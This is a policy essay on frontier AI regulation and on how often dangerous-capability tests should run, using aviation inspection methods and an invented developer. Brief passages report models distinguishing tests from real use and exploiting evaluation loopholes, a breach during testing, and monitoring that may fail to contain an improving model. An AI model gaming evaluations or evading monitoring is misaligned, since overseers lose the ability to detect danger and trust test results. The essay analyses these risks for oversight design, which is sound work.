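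The executive order that followed in June requires much less. It sets up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, has separate agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. These tests may well find dangerous capabilities, but a developer can legally decline to take part, and the order gives nobody the power to hold a model back because of a bad result.

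The White House accord of September 2026 concerns how companies supervise themselves. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). An auditor with access to Larkfield's records could notice the missed August test, but neither the auditor nor the government could use the accord to penalise the company.

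In November, Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie listed several bipartisan bills in Congress that would go further by requiring audits, evaluations before release and ways to shut down a dangerous system. Congress has not passed any of them.

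## Who decides whether a programme is effective, and what follows if it is not?

California, New York and Illinois check only whether a developer followed its own plan. The European Union also lets its regulator judge whether the developer's measures are good enough. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would give that judgement to government-licensed private organisations. None of these laws or proposals includes a ready-made testing schedule to impose on a developer whose own programme fails.

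### Compliance, adequacy and safety

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, runs its 50 break-in exercises every 90 days and records the results honestly. An auditor who compares the records with the plan will find that Larkfield complied. But all 50 exercises use copies of ordinary business networks, so they provide little evidence about whether the model could attack a power station's controls. If such an attack is a serious danger, the plan is inadequate even though Larkfield followed it.

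A model may be safe even if its testing programme is badly designed, because it may be very poor at attacking power stations. A well-designed programme can also miss a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for.

An auditor can check from dates and logs whether a company followed its programme. Judging whether the programme is adequate requires a stated limit on risk, and judging whether the model is safe requires examining the model itself. The FAA could treat light corrosion at repeat inspections as direct evidence that an airline's programme worked. Two years without a catastrophe at an AI company is much weaker evidence, because catastrophes would be rare even under a poor programme.

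| | Did the developer follow its plan? | Is the plan good enough? | Is the model too dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) and RAISE Act (New York) | Attorney general can sue | No assigned judge | No assigned judge |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Yearly auditor from 2028; attorney general can sue | No assigned judge | No assigned judge |
| EU AI Act | AI Office | AI Office | AI Office may test the model |
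| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Yearly auditor, for large developers | Licensed organisation, for very large developers | Secretary of Commerce, if a catastrophic risk is imminent |

None of these laws makes a developer obtain a certificate of safety before it releases a model.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, sorts developers by training computation and by their revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliated companies.

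| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each release; report critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; undergo a yearly compliance audit; send summaries on the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
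| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Retain a licensed organisation to assess whether its measures are adequate |

The spending test closes part of a gap in the state laws. A start-up that earned $60 million over three years while spending $3 billion would need a framework under the bill but not under California's SB 53. The reverse is true of a company that earns $600 million a year but has spent only $800 million on AI development in three years.

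A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days from enactment to set minimum requirements for frameworks. The Under Secretary might use that power to require a test at least every 90 days. This minimum would apply to every large developer, unlike a baseline programme. But Trahan's office describes the bill's rulemaking authority as "narrow", so a developer could argue that the requirement exceeded it.

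A yearly compliance auditor would report whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its framework, describe any material departures from it and assess the company's internal controls. The auditor could therefore find Larkfield substantially compliant despite the missed August test, as long as the report mentioned it. The auditor would need experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, but wouldn't need a licence.

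### How a licensed verifier would work

An *independent verification organisation* (IVO) is a private body that the government licenses to judge a developer's safety measures. Under the bill, an IVO would assess the framework, how the company is run, and how the company monitors risks and deals with those it finds. The assessment would cover internal use as well as public release.

An applicant for a licence would submit its proposed tests and methods, its procedure for prescribing corrections, and a plan for keeping up with new technology. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only if she found the applicant independent of the AI industry and its plan adequate. She would have to revoke the licence if the methods became obsolete, or if a model the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. In the second case, the IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified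 the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

This gives an IVO a good reason to speak up. It may also encourage defensive reports, with so many recommendations that the important ones are hard to find. The licence matters more because IVOs would be nearly immune from lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and could sue only over death or serious physical injury. There is a case for the immunity, because few organisations would take the job if one missed flaw could cost them billions of dollars. But it would make action by the Under Secretary almost the only deterrent to carelessness.

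The IVO would choose how often to report, but would have to do so at least every six months. It would also have to report within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, for instance because the model had gained new abilities. The Under Secretary could order an additional assessment at any time. These rules set a repeat interval and triggers for judging the programme, while the developer's own testing schedule would still be in its framework.

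Suppose Larkfield is a very large developer and receives a report on March 1 in which the IVO considers 90 days too long and recommends weekly automated tests. Larkfield must send the IVO a written response by March 15. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether the response is adequate. By March 31, Larkfield must send that opinion and a summary of the findings to the Under Secretary, and publish the IVO's report with any permitted redactions.

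#### If the developer refuses

Larkfield might reply on time that it disagrees and intends to keep its 90-day interval. The bill requires a developer to describe the actions it "has taken or intends to take", but does not expressly require it to follow the recommendation. Larkfield could be fined for refusing access or responding late, but perhaps not for leaving its programme unchanged.

The Under Secretary might be able to fix this by regulation. The bill requires her to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", which could include an order to change a testing interval. But the IVO section lists the particular subsections whose violation can lead to a fine, and the list doesn't include those rules, so a developer could argue that it can't be fined for disobeying such an order.

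The bill also shifts the burden of proof, which a baseline programme places on the developer, to the government. Larkfield could continue its own programme after the IVO had found it inadequate, and the government would have to find grounds to stop it.

Congress could close the gap by letting the Under Secretary require a developer to follow a jointly drafted schedule if an IVO rejected the developer's response. The requirement would last until the developer had an adequate programme of its own. The order should come from the Under Secretary, not the IVO, because the courts are wary of private bodies that impose binding rules.

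### When is a catastrophic risk acceptable?

An IVO would judge whether a developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The U.S. House of Representatives text defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both, but it sets no maximum level of risk.

The simplest way to apply the definition is to compare expected values. If *B* is the expected benefit, *p* the probability of a catastrophe and *L* the loss it would cause, the mitigation is acceptable when

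*B* > *p* × *L*.

Say Larkfield's model would bring $20 billion in benefits and the catastrophe would cost $500 billion. A 1% chance of catastrophe means an expected loss of $5 billion, so the model passes, as it would at any probability below 4%. A model with $200 billion in benefits would pass at any probability below 40%.

An IVO would not have to use this formula. It could give more weight to very large losses, and the bill includes no method for valuing lives. But any version of the test allows a more profitable or useful model to pose more risk, provided the IVO counts those gains as benefits. Larkfield's own action level of 15 successful break-ins stays the same however much money the model makes.

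A reasonable case can be made for weighing a model's benefits against its risks. A model that helps researchers cure a disease may justify some risk, and requiring zero risk would rule out every frontier model. Drug regulators make similar comparisons, but a patient who takes a risky drug usually hopes to benefit from it, while the victims of an AI catastrophe might never have used the model.

The larger practical problem is that nobody can estimate *p* with much confidence. Two competent IVOs could disagree by a factor of ten over the same break-in scores. In the example above, Larkfield would pass with an estimate of 1% and fail with one of 10%. Unless the Under Secretary sets a common method or a clearer limit, the result may depend heavily on which IVO the developer hires.

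### Fines, corrective orders and suspension

A regulator would normally ask for information before imposing a penalty, and try a correction or a fine before stopping a company from using its model. The EU and the FRONTIER Act provide for most of these steps, but not for a standard replacement programme.

| Step | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act (pending) |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Commission may demand documents and access to the model | IVO gets access to records, staff and systems; Under Secretary may order another assessment |
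| Corrective order | Commission may require measures to reduce a systemic risk if its own evaluation raises serious concern | IVO recommends corrections; a court may order compliance with the law |
| Imposed programme | No ready-made programme, but the Commission can make a developer's promised measures binding | No ready-made programme |
| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Normally up to $1 million per violation per day |
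| Restriction or suspension | Commission may restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Secretary of Commerce may issue an emergency order |

The EU comes closest to imposing a programme on one company. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, a developer facing an order over a systemic risk can offer measures to reduce it, and the Commission can make that offer legally binding. If Larkfield offered weekly tests and the Commission made the offer binding, Larkfield could no longer choose to go back to testing every 90 days. This is still an own-plan arrangement, because the developer writes the measures itself, but a stricter body assesses them.

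The state laws rely on civil penalties. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, while New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The attorney general can also seek a civil penalty in Illinois. None of the three laws provides a baseline programme for a developer that keeps failing.

For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, or 0.01% of a year's revenue. The EU's maximum would be about $300 million. A single continuing violation of the FRONTIER Act could reach the same amount after 300 days, so the bill is severe on a company that refuses to comply but fairly lenient on one that corrects a missed test within a week. A court could impose much less than any of these maximums.

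#### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act's strongest sanction would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that found inadequate mitigation and an imminent risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary could start with a provisional order, and could skip the usual warning if the danger left no time for it. If Larkfield received such an order on June 1, it would have until June 11 to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. If it asked on June 11, a decision would be due by July 11. The provisional order would expire by July 16, so the Secretary might have only five days after the decision to issue a final order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding.

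These limits protect a developer from an indefinite shutdown on thin evidence. They also make delay risky for the government, because the Secretary can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. Courts could not normally review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, so for those first weeks Larkfield's main protection would be the hearing inside the Department of Commerce.

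An emergency order could work a little like an imposed testing programme. It must set conditions for lifting the suspension, and these could include a fresh set of break-in exercises with a score below 15. Ignoring the order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke it could go to prison for up to ten years. But the Secretary could use this power only against an imminent catastrophic risk, and so could not use it on a developer with a mediocre testing programme and no obvious emergency.

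The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore ask a court to block a restriction imposed on those grounds without following the procedure. Whether this rule would have applied to the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models depends on the grounds the government gave for them.

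A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give shutdown powers to the Department of Homeland Security. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), covered companies would have to keep the ability to stop their systems and would face penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Its sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it might not have covered that breach, because it applies to systems offered to outsiders and to incidents outside structured testing. The breach began during a test and involved an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would at least extend to internal use.

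### From the June draft to December

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much broader discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. That draft would have required every developer with revenue above $500 million to have a licensed IVO check both compliance and adequacy, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office. The July bill keeps the adequacy assessment only for very large developers. A company earning $1 billion a year, or $3 billion over 36 months, would have needed a full IVO assessment under the draft but would face at most a compliance audit under the bill.

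Other parts became stricter. The deadline for reporting most critical incidents fell from 15 days to 72 hours, and the summary of the June draft mentions no emergency orders. However, the FRONTIER Act omits the draft's whistleblower protections.

The June draft of the federal law would have overridden, for three years, state laws aimed at AI model development. The July version narrowed the override to state laws on transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting, but removed the time limit. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its override of state laws would make it do more harm than good.

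The July bill could also leave a temporary gap, because it would bar states from enforcing their frontier AI laws as soon as it took effect but give large developers a year to publish a framework under federal law. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. It also asked Congress to keep the state laws until federal replacements were ready and to clarify some of the auditing provisions.

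Congress had not passed the bill by the start of December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a legislative tracker's record from September, lists only its introduction on July 23 and referral to committees. Saxena reported that month that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

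According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, Trahan's planned revision would add disclosure and audit duties for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. It would also leave stronger state laws in place, which would reduce the problem of a gap. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that two of three panellists at a conference on December 1 doubted that a comprehensive federal AI law would pass within a year.

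### The enforcement record so far

There is very little enforcement to learn from. Of the three state laws, only SB 53 is in force so far.

In the best-known accusation under SB 53, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model working against its developer. OpenAI argued that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. The two sides disagreed about what OpenAI's own framework meant, and more precise wording would have left less room for disagreement.

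No fine or court order under SB 53 appears to have followed from that case or any other. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and does not appear to have used it against a frontier developer. It can send requests for information without announcing them, so the public record may understate what it has done.

The lack of fines is weak evidence that developers are complying. California keeps developers' summaries on internal use confidential, and an attorney general needs time to build a case. Nobody yet knows how a court would treat a vague testing promise or a single missed test.

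### Can outside checkers do the job?

#### Too few qualified auditors

An IVO needs people who can design dangerous-capability tests and are willing to work outside the companies that pay most for that skill. Ziosi and her co-authors at Carnegie concluded that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Assessing whether a programme is adequate requires more than SB 53 does.

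The FRONTIER Act allows for a slow start. Very large developers would have a year to hire an IVO after the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for a client. IVOs could subcontract specialist work while staying responsible for it, and the congressional auditor would report on the market every year. But read literally, the Act would start the one-year period for every very large developer as soon as one IVO had room for one client. It would be better to start the period only when there was enough capacity for all of them.

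A small market would also make it harder to discipline bad IVOs. If only two existed, revoking one licence could leave several developers without an assessor. The Under Secretary would then have to choose between keeping a poor IVO licensed and leaving those developers unassessed.

#### Auditors who depend on the companies they check

Keith reports that Utah legislators are considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor that gives a client a failing result may lose that client, even if nobody asks it to change a finding.

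The FRONTIER Act bars a developer and its compliance auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars any payment that depends on the result. IVOs would have to disclose their funding. These rules address the most obvious conflicts, but the developer would still choose its IVO, and the bill does not expressly bar it from replacing one after a critical report. The Under Secretary could order a second assessment to check the first. Having her assign the IVO from a list, with the developer paying a fixed fee, would be simpler.

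California legislators have considered other remedies. SB 813, as drafted in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have had a defence against some lawsuits. A lenient certificate could therefore leave victims worse off than no certificate. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. Enrolment makes it easier to trace a bad auditor, but it doesn't change who pays auditors.

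Public inspectors are not a complete answer either, as the FAA's poor oversight of Aloha Airlines showed.

#### Limited access

A developer has legitimate reasons to control access, since a stolen model could do more damage than a missed test. But an assessor who sees only selected results can't tell whether the developer left out the worst ones.

The bill gives IVOs timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and a developer that refused access could face daily fines. Developers may impose security rules on IVOs only if these are reasonable and narrowly designed to protect trade secrets and confidential information. The compliance auditor could face tighter limits, including restrictions on taking notes. An IVO's report would also have to describe any material limit on its access, so a developer could not present a partial inspection as a clean result.

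It is less clear whether "systems" would include the version testers often need, which has no safety refusals. The Under Secretary could settle this when she writes the minimum requirements for assessments.

#### Agencies without enough expertise

Someone in government has to know whether an IVO's methods are sound. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, another panellist Keith quotes, questioned whether existing federal agencies have the expertise and coordination to oversee AI. The new Under Secretary would have to write several sets of rules in 180 days, license the IVOs and review every incident report developers submitted.

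The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the government's AI testing centre from 2027 to 2029, and allowed it to pay technical experts more than the normal federal pay scale allows. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent budget. It provides for fees from large developers, but only to cover the cost of registering them.

Private IVOs would save the agency from assessing every developer itself, but it would still have to decide what a good assessment is. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued on the same panel that legislators must first define what an AI audit measures, and suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Their standards would help with record-keeping and internal controls, but judging whether a 90-day interval is short enough would require evidence about how fast a model's dangerous abilities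 change.

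## When should the first test come, and how long may the gap to the next one be?

A developer should run the first test before anyone outside its testing team uses the model. The right gap before the next test depends on how fast a dangerous ability grows, and aircraft engineers have a method for turning growth rates into inspection intervals. Their method gives an interval of about three months when applied to the fastest published estimate of AI progress and a test that gives warning at a quarter of the dangerous level. But the method assumes steady growth, and AI models often improve in jumps, so a fixed interval can't be the only rule.

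### Calendar, change and events

Larkfield, the invented developer, times its repeat tests using a 90-day limit, a 10% limit on added training computation, and trigger events. One trigger, a new tool, brought its second test forward by 45 days.

| Clock | What it catches | What it misses | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Slow gains, including those from users' better methods | Anything that comes and goes between two dates | Test the day before a major upgrade |
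| Amount of change | Faster development, which brings the next test forward | Gains from sources that nobody counts | Split an upgrade into pieces that each stay below the limit |
| Event | A jump in ability with a new model, or a new use of an old one | Gradual change with no event to mark it | Call internal deployment a "pilot", or leave an incident out of the log |

Calendar rules are easy to audit, and they require a test even if the model hasn't changed. But a six-month calendar can miss several new models between tests. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three unreleased Anthropic models finished training between July and October 2026. A developer with that timetable and test dates of July 1 and January 1 could be using all three before the January test.

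A change clock brings tests closer together when development speeds up, provided that it counts the right kind of change. Training computation alone is becoming a poor measure. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. One of these lets the model use more computing power while it works out an answer, which adds nothing to the training total.

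METR found that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (the plausible range was 1.5 to 2.8), and it was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. A rule that schedules tests by training computation might previously have required one test for every doubling of some ability. If computation kept growing at its old pace while the ability grew 1.9 times as fast, the ability would increase 3.7-fold between tests. Effective compute, the measure Anthropic once used, would capture some of the extra improvement because it also counts better algorithms, but the developer has to estimate their contribution itself.

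Larkfield could also stay under its 10% limit by increasing computation 9% at a time, and five such upgrades would add up to a 54% increase. Measuring the increase from the last test rather than the last upgrade prevents this.

New models are best tested on deadlines that run from an event, such as a new *checkpoint* (a saved copy of a model partway through training), the start of internal deployment, a release or an incident. Anyone can see when a model is released, but only the company has records of internal deployment, which may also be where most of the recent change has happened. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), argues that the public models alone are consistent with progress having jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Every schedule should include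 an incident trigger, though it leads to a test only after something has gone wrong.

Each clock has a gap that another one covers, so the sensible rule is to test at whichever comes first.

### Timing the first test

The US Air Force's *MIL-STD-1530C(USAF)*, a standard for aircraft structures, sets a deadline for the first inspection of parts in which cracks grow slowly. Engineers assume that a new part has the largest flaw it is likely to have, and work out how long that flaw would take to reach a critical size. The first inspection is due within half that time.

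For an AI model, the equivalent of the largest likely flaw is the highest level of dangerous ability it could plausibly start with. Say danger begins at 8 on some scale, Larkfield is confident its new model starts no higher than 2, and the ability doubles every four months. The model could reach 8 in eight months, so the first test would be due within four months.

Larkfield could rarely be that confident. If the new model might already be at 8, there may be no time left, so the only safe time for the first test is before anyone uses it. Even that can be too late, since the Hugging Face attack happened during testing. A developer that expects a model to come close to a dangerous level should therefore test checkpoints during training.

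### How engineers set a repeat interval

The FAA's *Fatigue Management Programs for In-Service Issues* (2011) explains the method for repeat inspections. Engineers establish the smallest crack that the inspection can detect, and the size at which the structure would fail under the load it is required to bear. They calculate *L*, the time a crack takes to grow from the detectable size to the critical one, and divide it by a safety factor *K* of at least 2:

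interval = *L* / *K*

If a crack takes 12,000 flights to grow from detectable to critical size, mechanics must look for it at least every 6,000 flights, so that they have at least two chances to find it in time. AFGROW's damage-tolerance handbook page *Slow Crack Growth Structure* explains that a similar factor of two allows for differences in materials, manufacturing quality and inspection reliability.

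The FAA lets a company choose how much analysis to do. A simple calculation with cautious assumptions is enough for a short interval, and a company that wants a longer one can justify it with more detailed analysis. An AI regulator could similarly assume by default that abilities grow fast, and give longer intervals to developers with good evidence that an ability grows slowly.

### The same calculation for an AI model

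Let an ability double every *T* months. The test gives warning at level *w*, and danger begins at level *d*. The lead time is then

*L* = *T* × log₂(*d*/*w*).

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the warning level *w* and the danger level *d*. If *d* is four times *w*, there are two doublings, so a doubling time *T* of four months gives a lead time of eight months. To allow two chances to catch the change in that time, tests must be four months apart.

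This depends on three assumptions: the ability grows steadily, the test measures it on a scale where doubling is meaningful, and someone knows the level at which the ability becomes dangerous.

The best-known figures for *T* come from METR's *time horizon*, the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon at a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) repeated the estimates in January with 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time was still 196 days over the whole period, but 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. METR corrected a measurement error in March, after publishing those figures. A later report on METR's work, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot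 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), gives a doubling time of four months.

The table assumes that danger begins at four times the warning level.

| Doubling time | Lead time | Interval for two chances | The same, with a month kept back for testing and response | Growth over six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 178 days | 89 days | 74 days | 4.1 times |
| 4 months | 8 months | 4 months | 3.5 months | 2.8 times |
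| 7 months | 14 months | 7 months | 6.5 months | 1.8 times |

Six months is the normal reporting cycle under the EU's code and the longest gap that Anthropic allows between its risk reports. At the fastest rate, an ability would grow 4.1-fold in that time, which is more than the margin between the warning level and the danger level, so a model just under the warning level at one test could be past the danger level before the next. A six-month interval guarantees one test inside the margin if the ability doubles every four months, and two if it doubles every seven months.

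In the worst case, the ability crosses the warning level right after a test, and the second of the two chances comes just as danger begins, leaving no time to run the test and act on the result. The fourth column therefore subtracts a month from the lead time before dividing by two.

A developer can also gain time by using a test that warns earlier, though this produces more false alarms. Each halving of *w* adds one doubling time to *L*. With an 89-day doubling time, a test that warns at a quarter of the dangerous level allows an interval of 89 days, while one that warns at an eighth allows about 134 days.

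The formula is easy to abuse for the same reason. A developer that claims danger begins at sixteen times the warning level, rather than four times, doubles its permitted interval without improving its test. Whoever approves the schedule should therefore also approve *d*.

Larkfield's 90 days happens to match the fastest row, but Larkfield can't put its scores into the formula because they are counts of successes out of 50. A rise from 6 to 11 doesn't mean the model became nearly twice as able, and no model can score more than 50.

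### How reliable are the growth rates?

The doubling time is the more reliable part of the data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, reworked METR's figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, although the author could not test one possible bias that might affect them. A 10% error in a four-month doubling time shifts the interval between tests by only 12 days.

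The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error in the human times, of a size the author thought worth testing, would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. If the error affects *w* and *d* equally, it cancels out of their ratio. But a developer might measure *w* on a benchmark and estimate *d* from real attacks, so that only one is wrong. The true ratio of *d* to *w* could then be 1.7 or 9.2 instead of 4, and with a four-month doubling time the right interval could be anywhere from 1.6 to 6.4 months. A regulator would gain more from determining the warning and danger levels accurately than from a more exact doubling time.

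Multiplying the time horizon by a given factor also doesn't always take the same amount of improvement in a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A model can therefore go from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Within the 2-to-30-minute range, the formula would overestimate how much warning a developer gets. Leading models passed that range some time ago, but a scale for biological or cyber ability could also have a range where difficulty barely rises, possibly just below the danger level.

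Some abilities also improve faster than others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds the recent speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can easily train models on the results. Models do worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America.

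Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, because the tasks OpenAI's models could complete inside the company lengthened far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If he is right, a three-month interval may be needlessly short for abilities that depend on messy, open-ended work. A longer interval would be risky for hacking. A break-in either works or fails, so developers can train models for it in much the same way as for programming, and hacking ability probably improves at closer to the extrapolated rate. A good schedule would have a separate interval for each failure mode.

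### Two chances with an imperfect test

If a test finds a dangerous ability 70% of the time and its misses are pure chance, it will miss twice in a row 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). Two rounds therefore find the ability 91% of the time, and a third raises that to 97%.

If the test misses an ability because the testers never try the technique that would bring it out, a second round will miss it for the same reason, and the detection rate will stay at 70% however often they repeat the test.

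The truth is probably somewhere in between. If the test always misses the same 20% of dangerous models and catches 87.5% of the rest in each round, one round still catches 70% of dangerous models, two rounds catch 79%, and no number of rounds catches more than 80%.

There are good reasons to expect successive tests to miss the same danger. Anthropic once found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. A model that recognises a test in March will probably recognise it in June. A crack becomes easier to see as it grows, but a more capable model may be better at spotting tests, so the second test could be less likely than the first to catch the danger. Developers should therefore change the testers, tasks or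 methods between rounds. Running an unchanged test twice as often costs more and may add very little safety.

### Where the comparison with cracks breaks down

A new AI model may skip several capability levels when it replaces an older one, whereas a crack grows through every size before it reaches the critical one. In METR's January table, the time horizon rose 3.2-fold from Claude Opus 4 (101 minutes) to Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes), with only smaller upgrades in between. OpenAI's rose 1.8-fold from o3 to GPT-5. The error ranges are wide, but a step only slightly larger than Anthropic's would cross the whole fourfold margin. No repeat interval protects against such a step, because there would be no model between the warning and danger levels to test.

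The formula is more useful within a training run. If three months of training raise an ability eightfold at a steady pace, the ability doubles every month. A fourfold margin then gives two months of lead time, so the developer would need to test a checkpoint every month. A shared schedule based only on the industry's average doubling time would not account for this growth.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not danger. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do eight hours of a professional's ordinary work. Harm can also begin at success rates well below 50%. An attacker whose model succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent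 attempts.

Tests also have a ceiling above which they can't measure reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. It had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks it expected to take at least eight hours, and had estimated the rest. If a model is above the ceiling, a tester can't tell whether the next doubling is far from danger or already past it. METR's November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but its title still describes AI capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). A regulator should require the warning level to be well below the highest level the test can measure.

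Even in aviation, more frequent inspections eventually stop being enough. *Widespread fatigue damage* means that cracks have formed at many points in the same structure and together weaken it. The US Air Force standard treats inspections as insufficient once this begins. For structures prone to it, the FAA's *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* does not allow companies to rely on inspections alone and requires them to replace or modify the parts. Similarly, once a developer's models routinely score above the danger level, further tests of that ability won't make them safer, and the developer has to improve its safeguards or restrict the models' use.

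Good safeguards might justify a longer interval before that point. The FAA allows a longer interval where a second part of the structure can carry the load after the first has failed. If Larkfield's monitoring could contain a dangerous model for four months, Larkfield could add those months to the eight-month lead time and test every six months. But the FAA warns that the second part ages too, and that some designs failed because nobody noticed the first failure. Monitoring would likewise become less able to contain a model that keeps improving, so Larkfield would have to keep testing the monitoring as well.

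### What frequent testing costs

METR typically needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model. It runs six attempts at every task, or about 1,000 in total. These should take about a day, but software breaks, tasks need repair, and several people have to check whether the model cheated. Two weeks is 16% of an 89-day interval and 7% of a seven-month one. METR doesn't say what an evaluation costs, but it says limited capacity keeps it from testing every model. It has listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a published time horizon.

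Writing the tests may become the bigger expense. If three professionals each need 16 hours for a task, timing them takes 48 hours of skilled work. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, a task as hard for the best models a year later would be eight times as long, and timing it would take 384 hours. Testers can estimate the human times instead, as METR mostly does for its longest tasks, but that makes the results less certain just as models approach the capability levels that matter.

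Moving from two full rounds a year to four would add about four weeks of testing a year. That is little extra work for a company that spends billions of dollars on AI, and the better chance of catching a dangerous ability justifies it. The shortage of qualified testers is a more serious problem, and Anthropic's complaint that its three-month deadline favoured frequent testing over thorough testing deserves some weight.

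A short automated test between the full rounds would ease both problems, even if it were much cruder. If it gave warning only at half the dangerous level, an 89-day doubling time would leave 89 days of lead time, enough for two runs at six-week intervals. Larkfield could easily run such a test every week. It could then hold full rounds less often, as long as the testers used them to look for what the automated test was missing.

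## What does a fixed schedule miss when failure modes are unknown?

Engineers can calculate a test interval only for a failure that somebody has already described, such as a growing crack. Larkfield, the invented developer, therefore can't calculate one for a failure nobody at the company has thought of, and running its break-in exercises more often probably won't reveal it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each discovered a failure it had not been testing for, and all three failures happened during tests.

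### Aircraft parts that do not wear out on schedule

Airlines once assumed that every part wears out, and that overhauling it at the right age would prevent most failures. United Airlines checked this by plotting the chance of failure at each age for many of its components. *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), a study for the US Department of Defense, reported the results. It founded *reliability-centred maintenance*, in which engineers choose each maintenance task according to how a part fails and what the failure would cause.

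The components fell into six patterns:

| How the chance of failure changes with age | Share of components |
|---|---|
| High at first, then low, then rising sharply | 4% |
| Low or slowly rising, then rising sharply | 2% |
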